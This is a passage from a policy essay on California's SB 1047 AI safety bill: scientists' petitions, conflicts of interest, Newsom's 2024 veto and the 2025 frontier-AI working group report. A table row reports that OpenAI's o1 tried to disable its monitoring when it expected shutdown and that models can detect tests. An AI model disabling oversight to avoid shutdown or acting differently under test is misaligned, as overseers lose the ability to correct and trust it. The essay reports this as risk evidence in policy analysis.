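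A survey is better evidence of opinion in a field than a petition, because its organisers choose whom to ask and can report how many answered. But the survey Wiener's office cited in February measured researchers' concern about AI, not their views on SB 1047.

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported SB 1047, opponents published a voter poll with loaded questions. Both sides then agreed on fairer wording for another poll, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25 percent. Newsom would have learned more about scientific opinion from a poll of AI researchers, with wording both camps accepted, than from any of the September letters.

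Comparing the number of signatures on two petitions also doesn't show a trend if the petitions ask for different things. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). That is about ten times as many as signed in September 2024. But the signers included Anthropic's chief executive and chief scientists at OpenAI and Meta, so signing was much less risky for their staff than contradicting an employer had been in 2024.

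### The interests on each side

Critics of Li pointed to her start-up, World Labs. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that the company had raised $230 million, and TIME named Andreessen Horowitz among its investors. Astral Codex Ten quoted the complaint that neither *Fortune*, which published Li's article, nor the members of Congress who relied on the article had mentioned World Labs. Readers should have been told about the company, especially since Pelosi recommended Li as an academic.

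It is less clear how much World Labs stood to lose. SB 1047 would have covered the company only if it spent more than 43 percent of the money it had raised on training a single model. Its direct interest was therefore small in the short run, though the company might have expected to grow, and its investor was fighting the bill. Li also co-directed a university institute, and her concern for students who depend on open-weight models is as consistent with that job as with her company's interests.

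LeCun's conflict of interest was more direct. His employer, Meta, opposed the bill and published the weights of its models, so the duty to consider what others might do with modified copies would have affected it more than companies that kept their models private. LeCun listed only his professorship at New York University on the petition. Signers could list more than one affiliation, as a doctoral student did with a university and the chip company AMD. But LeCun's post at Meta was common knowledge, and the press regularly mentioned it.

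The same point applies to Stoica and Zaharia, whose names at the top of the list made the petition look academic. Their company, Databricks, sells data and AI software to businesses and might have been hurt by a law that made open-weight models scarcer. But as Berkeley professors, they would have had reason to want those models for research even if they had never founded a company.

University researchers may also have had an interest in the bill's success, because it proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster. That incentive had weakened by late August. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* complained that legislators had reduced the cluster to "a mere feasibility study".

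Most accusations against the bill's supporters concerned the Center for AI Safety and its director, Dan Hendrycks. Goldman reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism, funded the Center, and that Hendrycks advised xAI. From the New World linked the Center to other wealthy donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. One petition signer told Newsom that supporters had set up companies to profit from the bill. The suspicion was plausible in principle, because a law requiring tests and audits creates work for businesses that provide them.

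Hendrycks responded to the charge of a conflict of interest by giving away about $20 million of equity in an AI company, according to Astral Codex Ten. This removed a financial motive from then on, but it did not show whether the equity had influenced him earlier, while his organisation was helping to shape the bill. His work for xAI is harder to interpret, because the company would have had to comply with SB 1047 if it trained a covered model, but so would the larger rivals it was trying to catch.

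The donations create a different kind of interest. A charity that raises funds to prevent AI disasters has a reason to keep people worried about them, even though a foundation does not earn money when a bill passes. Bankman-Fried's crimes are irrelevant to whether models need testing.

The employees' interests varied. Anthropic staff supported a bill that their company had helped amend and considered good on balance, while OpenAI staff risked their standing with an employer that opposed it. Some former employees may have had grievances. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), who both signed in September, had accused OpenAI in August of choosing to "fearmonger and offer excuses".

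Aaronson disclosed that he had spent two years on leave at OpenAI but was never offered equity. He then described the bill's opponents as people and companies who "all coincidentally" had strong financial stakes in avoiding regulation. The students who signed the veto petition are an obvious problem for that claim, as is Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who doubted the bill's benefits in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*.

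### When an interest should matter

Gonzalez told Newsom that the bill would kill the open-source development that AI research depends on, and an NVIDIA scientist predicted much the same. Nick Moran gave a more detailed argument in a comment on Aaronson's post. He wrote that the $10 million limit applied only to fine-tuning, so a developer would also have to plan for strangers combining its model with other software, no matter how much they spent. Moran doubted that anyone could test for this without keeping the weights private.

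Aaronson answered that if a developer's tests showed that a model could help almost anyone start a pandemic, and that a day of further training would remove its safeguards, a law that stopped the developer from publishing the weights would be working as intended. This reply is strong when the developer already knows of the danger, but weaker against Moran's point about dangers the developer has no practical way to discover. Readers can follow the exchange without knowing who owns shares in which companies.

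An expert's interests matter more when readers cannot check the expert's claim themselves. Both camps had asked readers for that kind of trust in August, when Bengio and colleagues called the risks probable and LeCun and Ng dismissed them. In such cases, it helps to ask whether the expert would have said the same thing if it were false.

In an example with invented numbers, a reader thinks a bill is equally likely to be good or bad. An expert with nothing at stake would oppose 80 percent of bad bills and 20 percent of good ones. That expert's opposition should raise the reader's estimate that the bill is bad from 50 to 80 percent. An expert whose company would lose money might oppose 95 percent of bad bills and 80 percent of good ones, so their opposition should raise the estimate only to 54 percent.

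By the same reasoning, people who speak against their interests, such as the 15 OpenAI employees, deserve extra weight. Suppose an employee would publicly support a good bill 20 percent of the time and a bad one 2 percent of the time. If the reader picked one employee at random and found a supporter, the chance that the bill was good would rise to 91 percent. But the signers volunteered rather than being picked at random. In a company of 1,000 people, the same figures would produce about 20 signatures for a bad bill, so a short list of dissenters is much weaker evidence than it appears.

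People's financial interests can also follow from their beliefs. Hendrycks may have founded a safety organisation because he already thought AI was dangerous, and Li may have started a company because she already thought AI would do good. In that case, they would have held the same positions without the money.

Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Lemley said that the bill required companies to evaluate "all AI projects" for catastrophic risk, and called this overkill for a model designed to write poetry. But the bill applied only above certain computing power and cost thresholds, so a small poetry model would have been exempt. Anyone who trusted Lemley as a distinguished law professor would have been wrong about what the bill covered, but could have checked its definition of a covered model.

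## The veto of 29 September 2024 and what moved the governor

On 17 September 2024, with two weeks left to decide, Newsom publicly explained his concerns about SB 1047. He was on stage in San Francisco with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at its annual Dreamforce conference. The governor's office expected more than 40,000 people to attend (*TODAY*, 2024). TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) reports that he worried about the bill's "outsized impact" and about a chilling effect, "particularly in the open source community". He said that he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones and that he "can't solve for everything".

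He agreed with the bill's opponents only in part that afternoon. He suggested that people had probably exaggerated how quickly the bill would disrupt the industry, and that signing the wrong bills over several years was the greater danger. He also felt a responsibility to address "some of the more extreme concerns", which he said even the technology's strongest promoters shared. But Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) quotes him on California's lead in AI: "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." The same day he signed five narrower AI bills, which he called "surgical", on matters such as election deepfakes and digital copies of actors.

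Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket responded by lowering the bill's chance of becoming law from 46 to 20 percent that day, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Newsom vetoed it twelve days later, on a Sunday, one day before his deadline.

### The reasons he gave

Newsom (2024) began his veto letter to the Senate by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He wrote that the "key to the debate" was whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on the system's actual risks. He thought SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be equally or more dangerous.

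He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, took part in critical decisions or handled sensitive data, yet applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is a loose version of LeCun and Ng's view that the law should regulate applications. It is a misleading description of the bill, because the developer's duties attached to the model. A company that had tested its model and added safeguards would have had no extra duties each time a customer used it to summarise an email. Newsom also wrote that a new Board of Frontier Models would oversee the development of these models, although in the final text the board's main job was to approve regulations.

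Newsom's last reasons concerned evidence. He would not accept a law without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He didn't define the phrase, but it presumably means a study of how quickly models have been gaining abilities and where that leads. He wrote that California might well have to act without Congress, but that its approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He cited the federal AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks and his own agencies' studies of threats to critical infrastructure as examples of the right method.

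SB 1047 did rest on a simple trajectory analysis, Wiener's April argument that AI performance rises predictably with computing power. But he lacked evidence that danger would appear at the bill's threshold. Newsom could reasonably have called the analysis too thin, but he wrote as though there were none to assess.

The table sets his reasons beside the closest arguments that opponents had already made.

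| Newsom's reason | Closest earlier argument | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and computing power are the wrong test | Li called the threshold arbitrary; the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition called size a poor measure of risk | Close |
| Smaller models may be as dangerous | The same coalition | Close, though Li's concern was to protect small developers |
| A law for large models only gives false security | None in Li's article or the veto petition | No match |
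| The bill ignores how people use a system | LeCun and Ng on regulating applications | Close in principle |
| The bill could curtail innovation | Li, Lofgren and the veto petition | Close, but nearly every opponent had written this |
| Rules need an "empirical trajectory analysis" | The researchers' statement called AI risk forecasting unscientific | Partly opposed, since Newsom was asking for a forecast |
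| Rules need "empirical evidence and science" | Lofgren and Eshoo on the "lack of evidentiary basis"; the petition's "grounded in evidence" | Very close |
| Federal guidance will help "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety" | Lofgren's letter of 7 August | Identical wording |

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto most closely match the arguments of members of Congress and a business coalition. The scientists' own arguments appear in general form or not at all.

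### What he left out

Newsom named no scientists and did not mention that they disagreed. He wrote nothing about Li's main objections, which concerned open-weight models, the shutdown requirement and developers' liability for what others do. He also did not mention the students and university laboratories she wanted to protect.

Newsom's veto letter does not mention the shutdown requirement, which is easy to understand. Two days before the veto, Brookings had urged him to judge the bill by its actual text, which no longer supported Li's account of a "kill switch", and a careful lawyer would have dropped that objection. The omission of open-weight models is more surprising, because the academics' argument on that point was a good one and Newsom had used it himself at Dreamforce. A governor need not list every reason for a veto, so he may still have been worried about open source, but his letter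 cannot be cited as evidence that this argument decided the matter.

He also conceded a good deal to the bill's supporters, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

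Newsom's veto message and Lofgren's letter share the phrase "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", which is the best documentary clue to what his office had been reading. Two writers might independently call the bill "well-intentioned", as Pelosi and Newsom did, or describe something about AI as "in its infancy", as Lofgren and Newsom did, but they are much less likely to produce the same eight-word phrase. Unless both took it from an earlier document, someone who worked on the veto message had probably read Lofgren's letter or a briefing that drew on it. This is more likely because Newsom also contrasted demonstrable and hypothetical risks at Dreamforce, a contrast Lofgren also drew.

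But a borrowed phrase can't show why Newsom vetoed the bill. Staff often draft veto messages after the decision is made and look for respectable ways to justify it. If Newsom had decided on a veto because of tax revenue, his office could have copied the same words from the same letter. Newsom also didn't adopt Lofgren's whole position, since she wanted Washington to handle the issue and he thought California might have to act alone. And Lofgren was a politician interpreting research, so even if her letter did change his mind, that would be only indirect evidence of the scientists' influence.

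### Whether the objection about smaller models holds up

Newsom's most distinctive argument was that small models may be dangerous, so a law covering only large ones might do harm.

The first claim is plausible. Assembly staff had conceded that the threshold might miss dangerous models. Ashwinee Panda, one of the commentators whom Mowshowitz quoted, thought Newsom prescient because more developers were learning to use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Panda expected many of the abilities that could cause havoc to start appearing in small models as a result. But distillation requires a large model, and tests on that model would have given some warning of what the smaller models could soon do. There would have been no such warning for a specialised model trained from scratch on, say, genetic data, and the bill did not address that case.

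Newsom wrote that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. He could have made the point more strongly, because SB 1047 would have had difficulty keeping up. As computing became cheaper, increasingly capable models would have fallen below the bill's cost threshold.

The second claim is much weaker. SB 1047 would have left small models as lightly regulated as before, and the veto left large ones that way too. The bill could have made the public less safe only if it had led people to neglect other dangers, and Newsom offered no evidence that it would. He had just signed a series of bills that each dealt with one narrow problem, without worrying that they might create false confidence about the rest.

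Newsom's demand that the state look at "actual risks" is also hard to carry out, because finding those risks means testing models, and no state can require tests of every model that anyone trains. SB 1047 used size to decide which models to test, then used the tests to look for danger. There may be a better way to choose the models, but Newsom didn't propose one.

Pelosi thanked Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate". Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, pointed out that Newsom had just criticised the bill for exempting small models. The obvious fix, extending the bill to those models, would have burdened the start-ups and researchers for whom so many opponents had campaigned. The journalist Kelsey Piper, also quoted by Mowshowitz, doubted that anyone in California believed the exemption was the real reason for the veto.

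Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticized SB 1047, believed the part of Newsom's explanation about wanting to regulate AI by its uses, and thought this could be worse than the bill. California already required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI, and Ball feared that such paperwork would spread through the economy. Mowshowitz, who had supported SB 1047, agreed, and added that rules on use would do little about catastrophic risks.

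### The advisers named the same day

Alongside the veto, the Office of the Governor of California published a press release, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), which named three people who would help lead the state's effort to develop "responsible guardrails". One was Li, whom it called the "godmother of AI". The others were Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, and Jennifer Chayes, dean of the college of computing at Berkeley.

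Their task was to help produce "an empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, covering both capabilities and risks. Newsom rejected SB 1047 because, he told the Senate, it lacked almost exactly this kind of analysis, and he commissioned the study the same day.

In the release, Li wrote that governing AI effectively meant relying on "scientific evidence". Chayes stressed academic research and a strong innovation economy, but also protection from "grave harms". Cuéllar wrote of enormous benefits and "real risks". None of the three commented on SB 1047, and their statements were so general that Bengio or Hinton might have agreed with all of them.

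Newsom's choice of people was less neutral. He picked Li, the bill's best-known scientific opponent in California, and none of its best-known supporters. Russell, one of those supporters, would have been easy to find because he taught at Berkeley, where Chayes was a dean. Newsom may simply have been extending an existing arrangement, as Stanford and Berkeley had been working with his administration since his 2023 executive order on AI, and Li co-directed the Stanford institute involved.

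The release also announced that Newsom had signed SB 896, a bill by Senator Bill Dodd that required the state's emergency services office to assess the threats generative AI might pose to critical infrastructure, including threats of mass casualties. The office was already studying energy companies, and Newsom told it to examine water suppliers in the coming year and communications after that. The bill did not require developers to do anything about these threats. Newsom's staff counted 17 AI bills signed in 30 days but listed 18, perhaps because they added SB 896 at the last moment.

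### How the bill's supporters replied

Wiener responded that the governor had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said that because "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill, any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd".

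He was right about the contradiction, but his reply on evidence proves less than he wanted. Leading scientists can support a bill because of their judgement about the future, as they largely had in the August letter. Still, Newsom did not meet his own standard, since he cited no study of small models or of false confidence.

Wiener's more telling complaint was about timing. He said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes to the bill". Newsom acted differently on another technology bill he vetoed that weekend, which would have required human operators in driverless trucks. He said he had offered several amendments to that bill but its backers had refused them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

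Gary Marcus, who had defended the bill against Li in August, told KQED that legislators had weakened it until its value was mainly symbolic. He thought the veto signalled to Silicon Valley that it could "cause enormous chaos" and that probably nobody would make it clean up. Jack Clark of Anthropic was more diplomatic and welcomed Newsom's agreement that AI needed rules.

The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, although the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* noted that this would be unusual. The final text had received 30 votes in the Senate, enough for an override, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short.

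### What theory predicts when experts divide

Political scientists call groups of experts who sway governments epistemic communities. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined them as networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim in policy. His example was the experts who worked to protect the ozone layer. Some of the atmospheric scientists in that case kept to their scientific conclusions even though they worked for a company with money at stake.

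AI researchers in 2024 shared a discipline but disagreed about what would cause harm and whether a forecast counted as evidence, so they were not a single epistemic community. Haas wrote that economists as a whole are a profession, but that a school of economists, such as the Keynesians, can be an epistemic community. On that view, Newsom was hearing from two rival communities, or at least two loose camps.

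Haas observed that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into "contending factions", governments have tended to settle issues less on technical merits than on political ones. He wrote that some leaders defer to whoever offers credible technical help. Others accept only advice that serves ends they already have, or use information to justify a "wait and watch" policy and leave responsibility to somebody else later. But he warned that experts whom a leader consults for political reasons may push policy in a direction the leader did not intend.

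The theory should be applied here with some caution, because Haas was writing about agreements between countries, not a governor's veto. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the idea had developed little since 1992 and that most research on it dealt narrowly with groups of scientists and with single cases. Haas's advice on method is still useful. To show that experts had influence, a researcher has to trace what they did, identify its effect on the people deciding, and rule out other explanations.

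### Did the opposing scientists persuade him?

Li had unusual access to Newsom. She had interviewed him on stage earlier in the year, White and Korte (2024) reported in Politico (*Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*), and her institute was already a partner of his administration. The concern about open source that he voiced at Dreamforce was the academics' best argument. He made her an adviser on the day of the veto, so he presumably respected her judgement.

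Newsom himself gave the most direct evidence of private persuasion. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had watched two leaders in the field argue about the bill backstage at an AI conference. "Should I sign it, or should I not?" he recalled thinking, as one answered "absolutely" and the other "absolutely not". He did not name them, so they may have been executives and not scientists, and in his telling neither won the argument. He also said that with a bill like this the decision depended on "who the last person on the call was". He was probably half joking, but if he meant it, he was still open to persuasion in September. Nobody has reported who made the last call.

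The veto message is evidence against this explanation. If Li had persuaded Newsom, he would probably have repeated her main points, but he left them out. His argument about small models also conflicts with her wish to spare small developers. He may have adopted her general view that the bill was badly designed and let his staff find the reasons, but Lofgren, Pelosi and several companies had been telling him the same thing.

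### Did the split give him cover?

White and Korte reported that the bill's opponents hired leading lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz employed Jason Kinney, whom Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* described as a confidant of the governor. Ron Conway, an investor who had supported both Newsom and Wiener, opposed the bill and reportedly lobbied hard against it. Capitol Weekly called him someone Newsom "listens to on all things tech", but said it did not know what effect he had on particular bills. Conway was also one of more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall.

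Newsom had other reasons to listen to the industry. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised local opposition, especially from the industry that caused the sharpest swings in the state's income tax revenue. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, pointed to the presidency, since a politician planning to run has good reason not to anger technology donors. Pelosi, who was close to Newsom, praised the veto within an hour. Benioff, who hosted Newsom at Dreamforce, was godfather to Newsom's oldest child, although the reporting does not give Benioff's position on the bill.

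Most of this evidence shows motive and opportunity. The only large sum reported is the nearly $800,000 that Google and Facebook spent on lobbying in the first half of 2024, before the bill reached Newsom's desk, and it also covered dozens of other policies. No published account describes a conversation in which a donor or lobbyist changed Newsom's mind. The most damning accounts come from Transformer, The Guardian's opinion pages and Lovely's *Lies and deception*, all of which are hostile to the companies.

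Newsom also faced pressure to sign the bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it, more than 125 entertainers had written to him in its favour, and Elon Musk had endorsed it. Newsom did not always side with technology companies, and that month he signed a law against addictive social media feeds for children, over the objections of two industry groups. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, one of those groups, denied that Newsom was too close to the industry and said he was simply mindful of its jobs and taxes. Newsom may have sincerely held that concern, which would explain the veto without a hidden motive. He had openly told the Dreamforce audience that he wanted to keep California dominant.

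Newsom vetoed the driverless-truck requirement in both 2023 and 2024. The Los Angeles Times' account of that dispute describes unions and companies, but no rival camps of famous scientists. He was evidently capable of rejecting a technology bill without a split among scientists.

The split among scientists probably made the veto easier to defend. If Li, LeCun and the academics had all backed SB 1047, Newsom would have had trouble telling the Senate that the bill lacked a basis in "empirical evidence and science", and more trouble finding an adviser of Li's standing to announce that afternoon. Yet he could have made more use of the split. If he had mainly wanted political cover, he might have written that the world's leading researchers disagreed, which was true and would have been hard to answer.

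Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and one of the most vocal opponents of SB 1047, told Fortune (2024) in December that he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," he said. As far as the reporting shows, he did not warn Newsom of this bias in September.

### Did the split make him wait for evidence?

This is the explanation closest to Newsom's own. He told the Los Angeles Times that the bill had "divided so many folks", promised to work on legislation with academics the following year, and asked for a study of the question on which the scientists had the least evidence. These actions are consistent with his being sincerely unsure which experts were right.

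His earlier conduct fits this explanation less well. The scientists had been disagreeing in public since at least July. If Newsom wanted a trajectory analysis before deciding, he could have asked for one then, or proposed amendments that delayed the strictest duties until the analysis was finished. By Wiener's account, his office gave no such input. A governor who wanted to resolve the dispute would normally hear from both camps, but Li was the only prominent participant he appointed.

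Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, told White and Korte that it was "ironic" to entrust safety rules to people who had opposed them so vocally, and doubted that anything meaningful would result. Li replied that it would be ironic to write such rules without the experts who build AI. If academics and start-up leaders had a conflict of interest, she added, so did the large technology companies, which had long had the most influence. Her reply justified including people like her, but Olle had objected to putting them in charge.

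Newsom may have been both waiting for evidence and looking for political cover, and either motive could have produced the same veto message. On the public record, his concern for the industry seems enough to explain the veto, while the scientific dispute better explains why he promised further study and a panel of academics. A governor waiting for evidence should have been willing to sign a law on frontier models once his advisers had reported, even if the companies still disliked it, whereas one who only wanted cover would have had little reason to act on the report.

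## October 2024 to June 2025: the working group and the dispute over evidence

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked Li, Jennifer Chayes and Tino Cuéllar to help the state study frontier models. They became co-leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), dated 11 December, promised a draft in the first quarter of 2025, a round of public comment and a final report by summer. The group published the draft on 18 March and the final report on 17 June.

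### Who wrote and reviewed the report

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment led the writing of the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Of its 23 authors, 14 were from Stanford, five from Berkeley and four from Carnegie. None listed a company as an affiliation, although Li had founded World Labs.

| Person | Position on SB 1047 | Part in the report |
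|---|---|---|
| Fei-Fei Li | Opposed it in *Fortune* | Co-lead |
| Joseph Gonzalez | Signed the veto petition | Senior adviser |
| Ion Stoica | Headed the veto petition | Reviewed the draft |
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed the August letter | Reviewed the draft |
| Lawrence Lessig | Signed the August letter | Reviewed the draft |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell | Signed the August letter | None listed |

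Bengio and Lessig, two prominent supporters of the bill, were among the draft's 24 reviewers, as was Stoica. None of the four professors behind the August letter helped write the draft. The working group published the reviewers' names but not their comments, so nobody outside the group can tell what changes they asked for or whether the group made them.

Bengio's influence is easier to see in the report's sources. Newsom had rejected a bill that Bengio supported, but the study Newsom commissioned took much of its science on AI's capabilities and dangers from the International AI Safety Report (2025), which Bengio led and 96 experts produced. Hinton and Russell contributed to that report, as did four of the working group's authors, including Bommasani.

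The public had three weeks to comment on the draft. The Computing Community Consortium's *California Seeks Feedback on Draft Report Guiding Oversight of AI Frontier Models* (2025) passed the invitation on to computing researchers, with a deadline of 8 April. The working group received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from universities, businesses and civil society groups. It summarised the comments without attributing them, but some respondents published their own. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, the lawyers Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) wrote about liability and insurance.

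### What changed between March and June

In March the working group described the evidence that AI could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons as "inconclusive", according to SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025). In June the group still used the word, and applied it to the evidence on loss of control and large-scale job losses too. But it also added several paragraphs on new findings, stating that evidence had grown, even since March, that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and that people could lose control of AI. The two statements are compatible because the evidence could have grown and still been inconclusive.

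They also reworded a sentence about people who expected disaster, changing "those who speculate about the most extreme risks" in March to "those whose analysis points to" such risks by June. In both versions the writers said they were unsure whether these people were right, but warned that inaction would be extremely harmful if they were. The later wording treats Bengio's side as having reasons rather than guessing.

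| Risk | Evidence in the June version | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test; OpenAI judged its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats | Whether a novice with a model could do the laboratory work |
| Cyberattacks | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the company's early warning threshold, so Google thought a version within months might greatly assist serious attacks | Whether real attackers would do more damage |
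| Loss of control | OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its monitoring in 5 percent of tests in which it expected to be shut down; models could often detect that they were being tested | Whether models would act this way outside tests |

Some of this evidence appeared after the draft came out. OpenAI published its assessment of o3 in April, and in May Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Newsom had neither finding in September 2024, so they cannot show that he misread the evidence he had. They suggest, however, that the August letter's forecast of serious risks within years was reasonable.

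Much of the evidence came from the companies themselves. A company may exaggerate a model's abilities to impress customers, but it has less reason to advertise that its product might help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's safeguards were also a burden on the company, which makes its concern more credible. The virology test came from outside the large developers, and Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation had helped sponsor SB 1047, co-wrote it.

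But the evidence was incomplete by the working group's own standard. Bommasani and colleagues told policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the added danger a model poses. Kapoor and colleagues had examined marginal risk in the paper Lofgren cited against the bill, which five of the working group's authors had co-written. A virology exam compares a model with experts, but it does not show how much more a novice could do with the model than with the internet.

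State officials had not settled on a description of these risks either. On 27 May, between the report's two versions, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) that the dangers of frontier models were "speculative and remote" for the moment, though possibly catastrophic. Three weeks later, Newsom's office announced the final report in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) and presented it as a reply to a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws. The announcement listed harms that existing California laws already addressed, such as child pornography, deepfakes and robocalls.

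Newsom had asked for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis", and after nine months of work the report only partly supplied one. The writers noted that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year and the training data about two and a half times. But they did not produce a single agreed forecast, and reported that experts disagreed on whether abilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, with partial evidence for all three.

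### What the working group recommended

The working group set out principles under the motto "trust but verify." Companies would describe their own safety work, and outsiders would have the means to check it. The group did not argue for or against any bill.

**Transparency.** Bommasani and colleagues wanted more public information on how developers obtain data, manage risks, protect model weights from theft and test models before release, and on how people then use the models. They measured the gaps with the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers. Developers averaged 47 percent for disclosing risks, 31 percent for disclosing measures against those risks and 15 percent for disclosing effects after release. Bommasani and his co-author Percy Liang had helped create the index, so the working group was relying partly on its own members' work. The Center for Democracy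 & Technology (2025), an advocacy group, noted in its comments that the overall average had risen from 37 to 58 out of 100 in seven months. Companies were evidently willing to disclose more without a law, at least while they were being scored.

The writers argued that developers could disclose much more at little cost, because they already produced most of the information for internal use. That is plausible for a description of tests a company has run, but less so for a frank estimate of how dangerous a model is, which a plaintiff's lawyer could later quote. The First Amendment also limits what a state can make companies disclose. The writers explained that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not too burdensome to provide. Requiring a company to describe its tests is therefore legally safer than requiring it to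 predict a catastrophe.

The working group suggested tracking the use of open-weight models through the platforms that host them for download. This partly avoided the problem at the centre of the 2024 dispute, because a platform can count downloads even though the original developer can't follow each copy.

**Outside assessment.** Developers test their own models or pay contractors to do it. The working group saw value in independent testers because there are thousands of them, they have more varied backgrounds, and they don't depend on the developer for money. But many companies' terms of service forbid the kind of probing that safety research requires, and researchers who break the terms risk losing their accounts or being sued. The group therefore favoured a "safe harbor", a legal protection for good-faith research like the one that computer security testers have. It also wanted a system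 for passing on flaws that testers found, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit of compliance. The working group praised outside checks but did not specify any such requirement. Some commenters thought even this praise was premature because auditors had no agreed standards and little access to the models. The researchers' statement had raised the same doubt about measurement in August 2024. Bommasani and colleagues agreed that methods for evaluating models were "nascent and ad hoc", but concluded that the state should help improve them.

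**Whistleblowers.** The report cited the AI employees' letter of June 2024, which complained that whistleblower law usually covers only illegal conduct. The report suggested also covering good-faith reports of other risks, such as the release of a model in breach of the company's own safety policy. It left open whether to protect contractors, as SB 1047 would have done, because companies would need extra reporting channels. It deliberately did not address enforcement or non-disclosure agreements, a large omission because such agreements had helped make the issue urgent.

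**Incident reporting.** The working group proposed a government system for reporting harm from AI models after their release, modelled on those for aircraft, vaccines and cyberattacks. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The group advised starting with a narrow list of reportable events, so that trivial reports would not obscure important ones, and sharing reports with whichever agency already had authority over the problem. It admitted that people often fail to file even mandatory reports, and that the federal cyber-incident system was estimated to cost several billion dollars over ten years.

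The working group suggested that a developer might be exempt from mandatory reporting if it had tested a model thoroughly and published a summary. This would reward testing, but the suggestion was weak because incident reports are valuable largely for revealing what the tests missed. The group had itself warned that models could often recognise a test, which might make the results look too reassuring.

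SB 1047 had contained some version of nearly all these measures. The scientists had hardly argued about them, and even Lofgren and Eshoo had praised some. The working group did not recommend requiring a shutdown capability, banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, or making developers responsible for altered copies. This helps explain why the draft was well received. SiliconANGLE reported that Dean Ball, who had criticised SB 1047, called the draft a "promising step", and that Wiener also welcomed it. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, ran the headline *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report*.

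### Thresholds and the veto message

Newsom had objected that SB 1047 covered models based on their cost and computing power instead of their actual risks. The working group compared four ways of deciding whom a rule should cover.

| Basis for the threshold | Example | When it can be known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Before training | Misses small companies with powerful models |
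| Cost | Computing power used in training | Before training, as an estimate | Predicts risk poorly and dates quickly |
| Model | Score on a test of hacking ability | After training | Few tests are trustworthy enough |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers of open models may not know |

Bommasani and colleagues agreed with Newsom that computing power was a poor measure of danger, and they gave better reasons than he had. They concluded that a state should not measure danger by training computation alone. Developers were learning to get more from the same amount of computing and were using large models' outputs to train small ones. They were also using more computing when models answer questions, which a training threshold doesn't count.

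But they did not reject it. They thought it might work best as an "initial filter", an easy way to find the models that need a closer look. SB 1047 used size in a similar way, but the bill also required every covered developer to write a safety protocol and hire an auditor, whatever the tests found.

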